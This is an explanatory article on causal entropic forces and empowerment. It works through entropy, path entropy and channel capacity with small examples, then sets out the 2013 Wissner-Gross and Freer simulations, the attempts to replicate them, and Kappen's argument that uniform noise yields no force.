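# Causal entropic forces, empowerment and the idea of keeping future options open

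## What do entropy and "keeping options open" mean here?

Causal entropic forces, empowerment and several related ideas form a family of theories about adaptive behaviour, with roots in statistical physics, artificial life and reinforcement learning. According to these theories, a system that tends to move toward states with many different possible futures will behave in ways that look purposeful, such as balancing a pole or staying out of dead ends, even though nobody has given it a goal. The system can be an animal, a robot or even a simple mechanical device. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) describes a force that pushes a physical system toward more diverse futures. Empowerment measures how much an agent (an animal, a program or anything else that selects actions) could change its surroundings in ways it can then detect.

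*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates the everyday intuition behind keeping options open with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no wine to open, and they decide this without comparing whole lives lived with and without it. Most people would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than in prison. Salge and colleagues think the common element is preparedness, since it is better to have options, other things being equal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, find the same idea in the board game Othello, where the number of moves open to a player, which game theorists call mobility, is a strong guide to how good a position is. They also apply the idea to quite different goods. More sugar around a bacterium means a longer life and more places to swim to, higher rank gives a chimpanzee more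 possible mates, and money gives a person more opportunities.

So a state is good if many things can still happen from it, or if an agent can still do many things from it. These conditions are different, and telling them apart takes some mostly elementary mathematics.

### The entropy of a coin, a die and a path

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone has seen it. For a random quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

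H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die has log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has 0.88 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. For n possible outcomes, entropy is highest, at log₂ n, when all of them are equally likely. Entropy is therefore like a count of possibilities on a logarithmic scale, reduced when some are likelier than others. Physicists usually take natural logarithms and multiply by Boltzmann's constant k, which changes only the units.

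When one uncertain event follows another, their entropies add up in a particular way. Suppose someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if it lands heads. The toss contributes 1 bit. The roll contributes 2.58 bits half of the time and nothing otherwise, so 1.29 bits on average, and the whole procedure has an entropy of 2.29 bits. This is the chain rule:

H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X).

The last term is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known, averaged over the values of X:

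H(Y|X) = −Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x).

A path is a sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and path entropy is the entropy of the probability distribution over all the paths that start from a given state. In general the chain rule gives a sum in which each step's uncertainty depends on everything that came before. The sum becomes much simpler for a Markov process, one in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, a short reply to Wissner-Gross and Freer, uses this simpler form. Write s(x) for the entropy of a single step taken from state x. Over T steps, the path entropy from x₀ is then

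S(x₀) = s(x₀) + E[s(x₁)] + … + E[s(x_{T−1})],

where E stands for the average over the states in which the process might find itself at that moment. In words, path entropy is the sum of the expected entropies of the steps.

*The Entropy of Conditional Markov Trajectories* (Kafsi, Grossglauser and Thiran, 2012) gives an example with five states. From state 1 the process moves to state 2 with probability 1/4 and to state 3 with probability 3/4. From state 3 it moves to state 2 or state 4 with equal probability. States 2 and 4 both lead directly to state 5, where the path ends. Only the steps from states 1 and 3 are uncertain, with entropies of 0.81 bits and 1 bit. Every path passes through state 1, and the probability of passing through state 3 is 3/4, so the path entropy is 0.81 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.56 bits. Calculating the entropy directly from the three possible paths, which have probabilities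 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8, gives the same answer.

If a single step is equally uncertain in every state, then all starting states have the same path entropy, even if those states lead to very different places. Kappen notes that if part of the system is hidden, the visible part is generally no longer Markov, so the simple sum in the formula fails.

### Forces that come from counting

The word "force" in this literature comes from the physics of things like rubber bands. Physicists call the complete arrangement of a system's parts a microstate. A macrostate is what a coarse measurement records, and it usually covers many microstates. A University of Illinois physics problem models a rubber band as a chain of N links, each equally likely to point left or right. The microstate is the list of lefts and rights, and the macrostate is the distance between the chain's two ends.

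Take ten links. Only one arrangement puts the far end ten links to the right of the start. There are 45 arrangements that put it six links to the right, and 252 that bring the two ends together. The entropy of a macrostate is k times the natural logarithm of its number of arrangements, so it falls as the chain stretches. In the lecture notes of Boal (2010), every arrangement of such a chain has the same energy, zero, so no link is pulling on anything. The chain resists stretching all the same, because random thermal jostling keeps carrying it back toward the macrostates with more arrangements. That resistance is an entropic force. In general form,

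F = T∇S,

where T is the temperature of the surroundings, S is the entropy of the macrostate, and the gradient ∇S, evaluated at the present macrostate, points in the direction in which entropy rises fastest. For a long chain of links of length a, with its ends a moderate distance R apart, the formula gives F ≈ −kTR/(Na²). The minus sign means that the force pulls the ends together, and it grows with the stretch, as in an ordinary spring.

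The force also grows with temperature, which is unusual for a spring. This is easy to check, because a stretched rubber band contracts when heated, as teaching notes from the Neher Lab point out. The University of Washington's *Entropy of a Rubber Band* describes the reverse effect, in which a relaxing band gains entropy, draws in heat and feels cold against the lip. Wissner-Gross and Freer kept the form F = T∇S but defined entropy over whole future paths instead of the present arrangements used in the rubber-band model.

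### How much gets through a channel

Entropy alone gives no indication of what caused the variety. For that, information theory has mutual information, the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Let X be the position of a light switch and Y the state of a lamp, and suppose the switch is up half of the time. If the lamp follows the switch, H(Y) is 1 bit and H(Y|X) is zero, so the mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|X), is 1 bit. If a loose wire makes the lamp flicker on and off at random, H(Y) is still 1 bit, but the switch's position no longer helps predict the lamp's state, so H(Y|X) is also 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. In *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, Chen and Prokopenko (2025) apply the same formula to an agent's past and future, and interpret it as the diversity of the future minus its unpredictability.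 Noise raises both terms, so noise alone does not increase the mutual information.

Mutual information depends on how someone happens to use the switch. If nobody ever touches it, the lamp never changes and the mutual information is zero, though the wiring is perfectly good. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best case over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max I(X;Y), with the maximum over all distributions p(x).

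If a lamp always follows its switch, the channel from switch to lamp has a capacity of 1 bit, even when nobody is there to use it. If the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, the capacity falls to about 0.53 bits. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's next n actions to what it observes afterwards. Klyubin and colleagues compare calculating it to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell of its body, because empowerment depends on what the body could do, regardless of what the agent actually does with it.

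### A grid with a pit in it

The remaining terms come from the theory of sequential decisions, whose standard model is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook describes it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward, a number the agent tries to accumulate. Several of the theories here replace the reward with a measure of future possibilities.

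In a small example, an agent stands on a three-by-three board, and the state is the square it occupies. It has the same five actions as in a maze that Salge and colleagues describe: move north, east, south or west, or stay put. If it tries to move into the outer wall, it stays where it is. One corner square is a pit. Once the agent enters the pit, every action leaves it there, which makes the pit an absorbing state. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh distinguish this from a terminating state, which ends the episode, after which the agent starts again in many training set-ups. An absorbing state is the better model for death or permanent switch-off, because the agent doesn't start again.

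A policy specifies the probability of each action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, the agent and the board together form an ordinary Markov process, and the path formula applies. Under the policy of picking all five actions with equal probability, a first step from the centre has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The second step starts from the centre again with probability 1/5, and otherwise from the middle of a side, where two of the five actions leave the agent in place and the step entropy drops to 1.92 bits. The expected entropy of the second step is therefore 2.00 bits and the total is 4.32. The same calculation from two other squares gives:

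| Starting square | Squares reachable within two steps | Path entropy over two steps, random policy |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 9 | 4.32 bits |
| Corner opposite the pit | 6 | 2.96 bits |
| Pit | 1 | 0 bits |

Both columns rank the squares in the same order, and either would steer an agent toward the middle of the board and away from the pit. But the first column counts only destinations, while path entropy also depends on the different routes to each destination. This is why the centre's path entropy of 4.32 bits exceeds log₂ 9, or 3.17.

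A horizon longer than two steps takes in more of the board but still cuts off sharply where it ends. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the future gradually instead. It multiplies the value of anything t steps away, whether a reward or an entropy, by γ to the power t. Sutton and Barto have their own five-by-five grid, on which the process never ends, and the Czech Technical University runs it as a demonstration with γ = 0.9. At that setting, something ten steps away has about 35% of its full weight, and 1 bit per step forever adds up to 10 bits.

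### Futures that may happen and futures an agent can choose

Now suppose a strong wind carries the agent north, east, south, west or nowhere at each step, with probability 1/5 each, whatever the agent tries to do. Walls and the pit work as before. The paths and their probabilities are the same as for the random policy on the calm board, so the path entropy from the centre is again 4.32 bits. But the agent's action no longer affects its next square, so the capacity of the channel from action to next square is zero, compared with 2.32 bits at the centre of the calm board.

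Path entropy can also be low when empowerment is high. If there is no wind and the agent's policy is always to stay put, its path entropy is zero from every square, because only one path is possible under that policy. From the centre, it could still reach any of the nine squares in two steps, so the capacity of its two-step channel is 3.17 bits.

"Keeping options open" could describe either path entropy or channel capacity. A sailor adrift in a storm could land in many places but has no control over which. Whether the sailor has many options depends on whether outcomes outside the sailor's control count as options, and path entropy, unless modified, counts them in full. Path entropy also has no definite value without an assumption about how the agent will behave along the way. Channel capacity doesn't need this assumption because it takes the maximum over everything the agent might do.

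## What did the 2013 paper propose, and what did its simulations do?

Wissner-Gross and Freer assumed that a system moves at random so that its path entropy would have a definite value. In their proposal, the surroundings randomly push the system into one of many possible futures, and the entropy of all those futures determines a force that acts on the system now. They offered this as a first step toward a formal physical relationship between intelligence and maximizing entropy.

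Wissner-Gross and Freer drew on several fields in which intelligence and entropy maximization had already seemed to be linked. Geoscientists had suggested that the maximization of entropy production, the rate at which a process generates entropy, lies behind planetary development and the emergence of life. In cosmology, the causal entropic principle of Raphael Bousso and colleagues uses the entropy produced in a causally connected region of space-time as a stand-in for the number of intelligent observers there. Wissner-Gross told the website io9 that he found Bousso's results very suggestive because they hinted at a more fundamental link between entropy production and intelligence. Another inspiration was computer Go, a game with far too many continuations to search exhaustively. Programs had begun to beat people at it, which Wissner-Gross and Freer credited to the maximization of accessible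 future game states. That description is loose. Go programs of the time did choose each move by sampling many futures, but they mostly rated a move by how often random continuations from it ended in a win.

Entropy production is an instantaneous rate, so a system that maximizes it takes the largest immediate gain, whatever happens later. Wissner-Gross and Freer instead wanted a bias toward entropy over the whole period from now to a horizon τ.

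### From arrangements to paths

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's version of an entropic force, a microstate is a whole path that the system could follow for a time τ through phase space, the space of all the positions and momenta of its parts. All the paths that begin at the same present state form one macrostate, and its entropy measures how varied the futures from that state are.

*Swarming Behavior of Causal-Entropically Driven Particles* (Beyer, 2016), a thesis from the Max Planck Institute in Göttingen, illustrates the idea on a chessboard. A particle stands one row above the bottom edge and takes three steps, each of them up, down, left or right. The edge blocks some paths, so the last two steps can go 16 ways after a first step up, but only 15 after a step left or right and 10 after a step down. Beyer treats all paths as equally likely, so the entropy for each first step is the natural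 logarithm of the count, which is 2.77 for up, 2.71 for left or right and 2.30 for down. The force points up the board, and the particle settles in the middle.

In continuous space nobody can count paths like this, and some are likelier than others. The general definition of causal path entropy is

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t).

Here X is the macrostate, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and Pr(x(t)|x(0)) is the probability that the system follows the path x(t) if it starts from x(0). The symbol Dx(t) means that the integral runs over all possible paths. Otherwise this is the entropy formula for a coin or a die, with natural logarithms and an integral in place of the sum.

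The surroundings follow a path of their own, x*(t), which nobody keeps track of. The probability of a system path therefore adds up every history of the surroundings that could accompany it:

Pr(x(t)|x(0)) = ∫ Pr(x(t), x*(t)|x(0)) Dx*(t).

The causal entropic force is the gradient of this entropy at the present state X₀, multiplied by the causal path temperature T_c:

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X₀.

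Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest interpreting T_c as the rate at which paths turn into one another in a hypothetical collection of all possible paths, by analogy with the thermal jostling of a rubber band. Because the collection is hypothetical, T_c in practice sets how strongly the system moves toward diverse futures.

The word "causal" means that paths are grouped by their starting point. The physicist Roderick Dewar had earlier worked with a more general path entropy, in which a macrostate can be defined over time, for example by an average along the whole path. Because such an average doesn't belong to a particular moment, the entropy gradient generally describes only a system's large-scale behaviour. If the present state defines the macrostate, the gradient is a force in a specific direction on particular parts of the system, which a simulation can apply immediately.

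### Where the force vanishes

Wissner-Gross and Freer give three limits in which the force is zero. In the first, the system's dynamics are the same everywhere, so the possible paths from one place are an exact copy of those from any other, and the entropy has no slope. The force also disappears as τ shrinks to zero, because the paths have no time to diverge. The third limit is when the system and its surroundings are both deterministic, since each state then has exactly one future.

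The force depends on both random jostling and some unevenness in the surroundings, such as a wall. On an endless empty plane, the force on a particle is zero, however hard its surroundings jostle it. If part of the plane is off limits, the particle can't take paths through that part, so the force points away from it.

### Random kicks and what follows them

Wissner-Gross and Freer derived a usable formula from the general definition for an ordinary mechanical system partly in contact with a heat reservoir, a large body at a fixed temperature T_r. Only some of the system's coordinates interact with the reservoir, and the causal entropic force acts on those same coordinates, which they call the forced degrees of freedom.

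Time advances in short intervals of length ε. During each interval, friction cancels the momentum that a forced coordinate had at the start, and the reservoir applies a random force f that stays constant until the interval ends. This force is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance mk_BT_r/ε², where m is the mass. It leaves the coordinate with an average kinetic energy of ½k_BT_r, the normal thermal amount. Gravity, collisions and the system's other internal forces, written h, act as usual.

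The calculation leaves the causal entropic force out of these hypothetical futures. At every moment, it covers what would happen if the system drifted from then on, even though the force will keep acting on the real system.

What remains is to find how the probability of a path changes when its starting position q(0) shifts slightly. The steps form a Markov process, so the probability of a path is a product of the probabilities of its steps:

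Pr(x(t)|x(0)) = Pr(x(ε)|x(0)) × Pr(x(2ε)|x(ε)) × …

Only the first factor contains q(0), so a small shift in the starting position matters only through the first step. If ε is short compared with the time over which the internal forces change, the position after that step is

q(ε) = q(0) + p(0)ε/2m + (f + h)ε²/2m,

where p(0) is the initial momentum. The kick is the only random term. The position q(ε) therefore has a Gaussian distribution whose centre moves with q(0) and whose variance is k_BT_rε²/4m.

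For a Gaussian distribution, the relative change in probability per unit shift of the centre equals the distance from the centre divided by the variance. Here the distance is fε²/2m, so the ratio is 2f/(k_BT_r), and the mass and the interval length both cancel. Ebmeier (2017), in *Simulations of Pedestrian Flow and Lane Formation through Causal Entropy*, writes this step out in full. Putting the result into the gradient gives the thermal form of the force on coordinate j:

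F_j = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t).

The force is an average of all the possible first kicks, weighted by −ln Pr for each path that follows. The weight is larger for a path with more alternatives.

Suppose a first kick of size 1 is equally likely to go left or right. A left kick has two equally likely continuations, and a right kick has eight. Each left-hand path then has probability 1/4 and a weight of 1.39, while each right-hand path has probability 1/16 and a weight of 2.77. The average of kick times weight is ½ × 2.77 − ½ × 1.39, or 0.69 to the right. If both sides had the same number of continuations, the kicks would cancel and there would be no force.

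The ratio T_c/T_r sets the overall strength of the force. Path diversity covers every part of the system, including parts on which no causal entropic force acts, so the force on a cart can depend on how a pole might move. But the random kicks have the same strength everywhere, and Kappen argues that noise of this kind produces no force.

### Estimating the force from sampled futures

A computer cannot follow every path, so it samples them by running many random walks of length τ from the present state. For each walk, it records the first kick and some measure of how much room the walk had. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent could do the same with a learned model of its world. The algorithm in their supplement uses volume fractions, the share of the space of paths that each sampled walk accounts for. The notes to dyth's GitHub reimplementation of the paper describe one way to calculate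 these fractions.

Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2018), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, give a complete estimator of this type. They assign each of N sampled walks a volume Ω, defined as 1/(N × Pr), so that an improbable path has a large volume. With T_c and T_r for the two temperatures, their estimate of the force is

F ≈ (2T_c/T_r) × the average over all walks of f(0) ln(Ω/⟨Ω⟩),

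where ⟨Ω⟩ is the mean volume. This is the thermal formula again. The definition of Ω makes −ln Pr equal to ln Ω plus a constant, and constants drop out because the kicks average to zero. A walk of exactly average volume contributes nothing, since ln 1 is zero. A roomier walk adds a push in the direction of its first kick, and a more cramped one adds a push the opposite way.

Nobody knows the probability of an individual walk through continuous space, so Hornischer and colleagues replace Ω with the squared radius of gyration, which is the mean squared distance of a walk's points from their own average position. A walk that runs into a wall or another particle folds back on itself, which reduces its radius and the weight of its first kick. During the sampling, everything else stays in its present position. The real particle then moves under the estimated force, friction and any collisions,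 without random kicks of its own.

Beyer used this method with walks of 15 steps. With 500 walks per particle at every time step, the particles behaved roughly as they should but vibrated rapidly. The vibration was weaker with 2,500 walks but still visible with 5,000. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of walks, so using ten times as many cuts the error to about a third but takes ten times as long. To measure the force between two particles cleanly, Beyer needed two million walks for each data point.

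Beyer found a case where the radius of gyration is a poor substitute for counting paths, an error that more sampling cannot correct. If a corridor opens off the bottom edge of the chessboard, a step down toward it leaves four fewer paths than a step up, so the force should point up. But the paths in the two directions have the same average radius of gyration, so the estimated force is zero. Long, thin passages stretch a walk out without offering many alternatives. Beyer considered drawing a tube around each walk and discarding walks whose tubes largely overlap, which would bring the estimate closer to a real count, but judged that this would take too much computation. Simulations that use the radius of gyration therefore show how particles behave when they head for places where random walks spread furthest, which are usually but not always the places with the most diverse futures.

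Hornischer and colleagues developed the method for groups of interacting agents and published a later version of the work as *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents* (2019). Ebmeier adapted it to pedestrians walking in opposite directions along a corridor.

### The particle and the pole

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems, recalculating the force as each one moved. The simplest was a particle in a two-dimensional box, with the force acting along both dimensions. The particle moved to the centre of the box. According to them, the centre is farthest from the boundaries overall, so a particle jostled at random has the greatest variety of paths from there.

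They compare this with ordinary diffusion, in which only the random kicks move the particle. The causal entropic force moves the particle itself to the centre. A diffusing particle's average position also drifts toward the centre, but only because the particle gradually becomes as likely to be on one side of the box as on the other. Its most likely position stays where it started.

The second system is a cart with a pole hinged to it, a standard exercise in control engineering and, as Wissner-Gross and Freer note, a standard model for walking on two legs. The pole starts out hanging straight down. The force acts only on the cart, so it can move the pole only by driving the cart back and forth. In the simulation, the cart swung the pole up and then kept it upright, with small wobbles that Wissner-Gross and Freer compared to the way people sway when standing still.

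The force favours the precarious upright position because it depends on the variety of paths that begin from the present state, and from the top it takes little energy to bring the pole to any other angle. A pole that whirled round would also pass through every angle, but Wissner-Gross and Freer argue that it would keep turning in one direction, which limits the range of angular momenta it can reach. Earlier experiments had shown that random shaking can help to keep an inverted pendulum upright. In this simulation, the mere possibility of future random kicks both lifted the pole from its lowest position and kept it upright.

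Wissner-Gross and Freer say that these explanations are informal. They give a plausible reason why an upright pole has higher path entropy than a hanging or whirling one, but not a derivation from the formula, and the paper's main text doesn't plot path entropy against the pole's angle.

Wissner-Gross and Freer found that interesting behaviour arose in all four systems only when the force's characteristic energy, k_BT_c, was larger than that of the system's own dynamics and the horizon was longer than the system's characteristic time. For the cart and pole, the system's characteristic energy is the energy needed to lift the hanging pole to the top, and its characteristic time is how long the pole takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity.

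Raising a 100-gram weight at the tip of a light, one-metre pole from the bottom to the top takes about 2 joules, so k_BT_c exceeds that energy only if T_c is above 1.4 × 10²³ kelvin. The centre of the Sun is at about 1.5 × 10⁷ kelvin. A much smaller pole would need a much lower T_c, but for objects that people can see, the causal path temperature has nothing to do with how hot anything is. The condition on time is much easier to meet. The same pole, released from the horizontal, swings through a semicircle in a little over a second, so a horizon of a few seconds would be enough.

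A force that is too weak cannot overcome gravity. If the horizon is too short, the hypothetical futures end before the pole has moved far, so states that would open up more options later have little effect on the calculation.

### The two puzzles

Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the other two systems to isolate tool use and social cooperation, two abilities that psychologists associate with the "cognitive niche". According to this theory, humans evolved an unusual combination of mental abilities that lets them adapt to competition faster than natural selection could change their bodies. Researchers have tested tool use and social cooperation in other animals.

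The tool puzzle is based on experiments in which chimpanzees and crows use one object to get at another in a space too narrow for them to reach into. A large disk represents the animal, and the causal entropic force acts only on that disk. One small disk lies in the open, and another sits inside a tube too narrow for the large disk to enter. In the simulation, the large disk knocked the loose small disk into the tube, where it hit the other small disk and dislodged it. The large disk could then push the freed disk around, which Wissner-Gross and Freer call a sort of "play".

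A disk stuck in a tube adds almost nothing to the variety of possible paths, because the large disk cannot move it directly. Once it is loose, its position and momentum can take many values, which increases the variety of paths for the whole system. The formula includes this gain because it covers all the disks, even those that no causal entropic force acts on.

The cooperation puzzle is based on experiments with chimpanzees, rooks and elephants, in which two animals must pull both ends of a rope at the same time to bring an object within reach. Two disks in separate compartments represent the animals. Each starts beside a lightweight "handle" disk, and a string connects the two handles. The string winds around a horizontal bar that can move up and down. The target disk sits on this bar, out of reach, and can slide sideways. If both animal disks push their handles down together, the bar brings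 the target down to them. If only one pushes, or if they push at different times, the downward force is much smaller, and one disk can end up pulling the string away from the other.

An independent causal entropic force acted on each animal disk. The disks exchanged no signals and had no instructions to cooperate. They started out of line, moved into alignment, and then pushed down on the handles together. The target came within reach, and both disks began to knock it about. Wissner-Gross and Freer give the same explanation as for the tool puzzle, that more paths are possible when the disks can hit the target than when they cannot.

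Wissner-Gross and Freer describe the two results as, to their knowledge, the first successful completion of such animal cognition tests by a simple physical process. They propose causal entropic forcing as a general, potentially universal, model of adaptive behaviour. The main text reports the outcomes in words and pictures but doesn't give the number of times each simulation ran or how often it succeeded, so readers can't tell from it how reliably the disks solved the puzzles.

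### What the designers chose

Wissner-Gross and Freer point out that T_c and τ alone determine the force. This is true of the general definition once the system is fixed, but they had to make many decisions to fix the system in their simulations. They chose which parts the force would act on and which would only respond to it, and they connected the heat reservoir only to those it acted on. They also set the reservoir's temperature and the boundaries of the region where paths could run.

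In the tool puzzle, Wissner-Gross and Freer made the tube wide enough for the small disk but too narrow for the large one. In the cooperation puzzle, they chose the masses and drag forces so that pulling together would work much better than pulling alone. They also placed the two animal disks asymmetrically so that the disks would have to coordinate when they started pushing.

A commenter in *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that anyone can run a simulation, see where the disks end up, and only then label them as a hand, a tool and a piece of food. This is probably an unfair account of how the puzzles came about. Wissner-Gross and Freer modelled both puzzles on existing animal experiments, so the disks' roles were clear beforehand, and some of their choices made the cooperation puzzle harder.

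The objection is stronger as a point about what the disks were doing. A chimpanzee in the real experiment wants the food, but the large disk would dislodge a pebble from the tube just as well, because the force depends only on how the disks can move. The designers arranged both puzzles so that releasing the object an animal would want also adds most to the variety of motion. If the food lay in the open and a worthless ball sat in the tube, the force would presumably favour freeing the ball. The same commenter argued that at least as much of the intelligence lies in choosing a quantity whose maximization gives the desired result as in maximizing it.

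### Attempts to reproduce the results

Wissner-Gross and Freer said they would put their general-purpose simulation software online. Other programmers have written their own versions, mostly of the particle in a box, with mixed results.

The most direct replication attempt is dyth's reimplementation of Wissner-Gross and Freer, which began in 2017 and follows the paper and its supplement. As of December 2024, it could not reliably reproduce even the box experiment. The particle did not move toward the centre, and dyth, who did not know why, asked others for help.

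Dyth's earlier version of Wissner-Gross and Freer's algorithm, described in notes from November 2024, ran random walks (200 in its sample settings), estimated how likely each end point was, and moved the particle toward the likeliest one. The 2013 formula gives more weight to less probable paths, so this rule was backwards. The program's arrow did point the wrong way, and dyth suspected a mistake in the code. The later version compares whole walks instead of end points. It estimates how densely the other walks crowd around each one, then scales these densities to add up to one and uses the results as the volume fractions. For Hornischer and colleagues, however, volume is the inverse of probability, so a crowded walk should have a small volume. If the program uses densities in place of volumes, the force again has the wrong sign. That would be enough to explain the later version's failure,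 but it is only a guess from the description.

*Notes On Entropic Forcing*, a personal blog post, reports a better outcome with a different program. The program tries several first actions, follows each with a series of random ones, and estimates how crowded the region around each final state is. It then sums the first actions, weighting each by the negative of its crowding estimate, so that actions leading to crowded regions push the particle the opposite way. The particle ends up near the centre of the box and stays there. But the program uses final states instead of paths and weights them by density instead of using a logarithm, so it succeeds with a rule related to the 2013 paper's, not the same one. Beyer likewise reports that the estimator based on the radius of gyration is good at keeping particles away from walls.

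All of this supports the result for the box, the easiest of the four systems, at least for rules close to the original. None of these programs simulates the tool puzzle or the cooperation puzzle, the results that drew the most attention, so the evidence for those still comes from Wissner-Gross and Freer's own simulations.

Other projects borrow the idea but change the calculation. In *AutonomousAgents*, Fishberg, Wong and Huver steer a program through mazes by running random continuations after a left turn and after a right turn, then taking the turn with more acceptable outcomes. They use similar code to play checkers. This method counts futures directly, without computing a force or gradient, and someone has to decide which outcomes are acceptable.

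In *Fractal AI*, Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester (2018) add a reward. Like the 2013 paper's method, their planning method considers all the paths from the present state up to a horizon τ, which they call a causal cone, and groups these paths by their first action. But it aims to distribute its sampled futures in proportion to the reward at each state, with zero reward for "dead" states, in which the agent can no longer affect anything. They tested the method on Atari video games and a simulated rocket. Their example is also a cart and pole. If the pole is tipping, pushing the wrong way lets it fall and leaves a single possible future with no reward, while pushing the right way restores it and brings more futures and a higher reward. Since their reward includes keeping the pole high, success in their version doesn't show that diversity of futures would have been enough. In Wissner-Gross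 and Freer's simulation, the cart raised the pole without any such reward.

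## Do the physics and mathematics of the force hold up?

Kappen raises a more basic problem than the mixed record of replications. He argues that causal path entropy, as Wissner-Gross and Freer define it, is the same for every starting state in systems like theirs. If so, the entropy has no gradient and cannot produce a force, and the behaviour in the simulations would need another explanation.

### Noise that is the same everywhere

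Kappen considers a system that moves in short steps. Each step adds a drift, which depends on the current state, and a random kick. The state includes momenta as well as positions, so the drift can include the effects of gravity, springs and hinges. The model therefore covers every classical mechanical system with additive noise.

The next state then has a Gaussian distribution. The drift sets its centre and the kick sets its width. In one dimension, a Gaussian distribution with variance ν has an entropy of

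s = ½ ln(2πeν),

which depends on the width but not on the centre. If the kicks have the same variance everywhere, every step contributes the same amount from every state. By the chain rule, the path entropy over T steps is then T × s wherever the path begins. Its gradient is zero, and so is the force.

Wissner-Gross and Freer's model meets this condition because their reservoir's kicks are equally strong everywhere. Their final formula, which weights each path's first kick by the path's −ln Pr, also gives zero. If every sequence of Gaussian kicks produces its own path, −ln Pr is a constant plus a sum of squared kicks. Equal kicks to the left and right therefore have the same weight and cancel. Such noise cannot produce the earlier example, with two continuations on the left and eight on the right, because the same range of kicks follows every state.

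On Kappen's calculation, an upright pole has no more path entropy than a hanging one, which is awkward for the informal explanation of the cart and pole. That explanation relies on the fact that a pole at the top can soon reach almost any angle, while the same kicks barely move a hanging one. But path entropy adds up the uncertainty of each step, given the state before it, so it doesn't depend on how far apart the paths end up.

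*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), an introduction to a theory of self-organization, contains the same result in a different setting. Once the initial state is known, random fluctuations are the only source of uncertainty about the path, so their size determines the path entropy. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) repeats this and states the assumption that the fluctuations are equally large in every state. Without that assumption, there would be a force. In a box with stronger fluctuations on one side, it would push a particle toward that side, whether or not the stronger fluctuations opened up anything useful.

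Kappen also considers what happens as the steps become infinitely short. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 per second and the horizon is one second. The path entropy is −88 nats (units based on natural logarithms) with 100 steps, −2,035 with 1,000 and about −31,900 with 10,000, and it keeps falling without bound. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative.) This alone would not rule out a force, which depends only on differences in path entropy between starting states, but for uniform noise those differences are zero at every step length.

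A relative entropy avoids the infinity. It compares the actual process, with drift f, to a reference process that has the same noise but a different drift g. In one dimension it is

K(x₀) = ½ E[∫ (f − g)²/ν dt],

where the average runs over the actual paths from x₀. This quantity, which control theorists use as a cost of steering, can differ between starting states. Kappen accepts that its gradient might be the force that Wissner-Gross and Freer reported. But they specify no reference process, and the choice matters a great deal. If the reference drift is the same as the actual drift, K is zero everywhere and the force disappears again.

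### What a wall changes

Kappen allows that walls could make a difference if they absorb whatever hits them. A small example shows how much depends on the type of wall. A walker on sites 0, 1, 2 and so on moves left or right with equal probability at each step, over a horizon of two steps. There is no site to the left of 0, so the model needs a rule for what happens when the walker tries to step left from 0.

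Suppose that site 0 forces a move to the right. A walker that starts there has no choice at the first step and a fair choice at the second, so its path entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. From site 1, the first step contributes 0.69 nats. The second contributes 0.69 only if the walker went right, which happens half the time, so the total is 1.04. From site 2, both steps are fair choices and the total is 1.39. Entropy rises away from the wall, so the causal entropic force points away from it.

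Now suppose that a walker at site 0 stays or moves right with equal probability. Every step from every site then has two equally likely outcomes, so the slope disappears.

| Starting site | Path entropy if site 0 forces a move right | Path entropy if the walker at site 0 stays or moves right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 nats | 1.39 nats |
| 1 | 1.04 nats | 1.39 nats |
| 2 | 1.39 nats | 1.39 nats |

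Either rule could describe a bounce. If the walker must move right from site 0, a kick in either direction takes it to site 1, so the kick cannot be identified from the path. If a kick to the left can instead leave the walker at site 0, the two kicks have different results and can be told apart. *Symbolic Dynamics for Discrete Adaptive Games* gives a general bound that covers both cases. When noise is the only source of randomness, the entropy rate of the states cannot exceed the entropy of the noise. A wall can therefore reduce path entropy by giving different kicks the same result, but no arrangement of walls can raise it above that limit.

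Kappen says that all collisions in the 2013 examples are elastic, meaning that particles bounce off walls without losing energy. He treats a particle's path after a bounce as a mirror image of the path it would have taken without the wall, and concludes that bounces don't change the entropy. Whether he is right depends on how the state is defined.

Suppose a particle starts one metre from a wall. Without the wall, it would be equally likely to end up anywhere from one metre behind the wall's position to three metres in front, a distribution four metres wide with an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The wall reflects the part behind it onto the first metre in front, which now holds half of the probability, and the entropy of the particle's position falls to 1.04 nats. But the particle can reach each point in that first metre either on its way toward the wall or on its way back after bouncing.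 Its momentum differs between the two cases, so recording momentum as well as position makes the reflection one-to-one and restores the missing entropy.

Wissner-Gross and Freer define paths through both positions and momenta, so Kappen's remark about elastic walls is correct for their definition. It would be wrong if a path were defined as a record of positions taken at intervals, because a wall would then create a slope.

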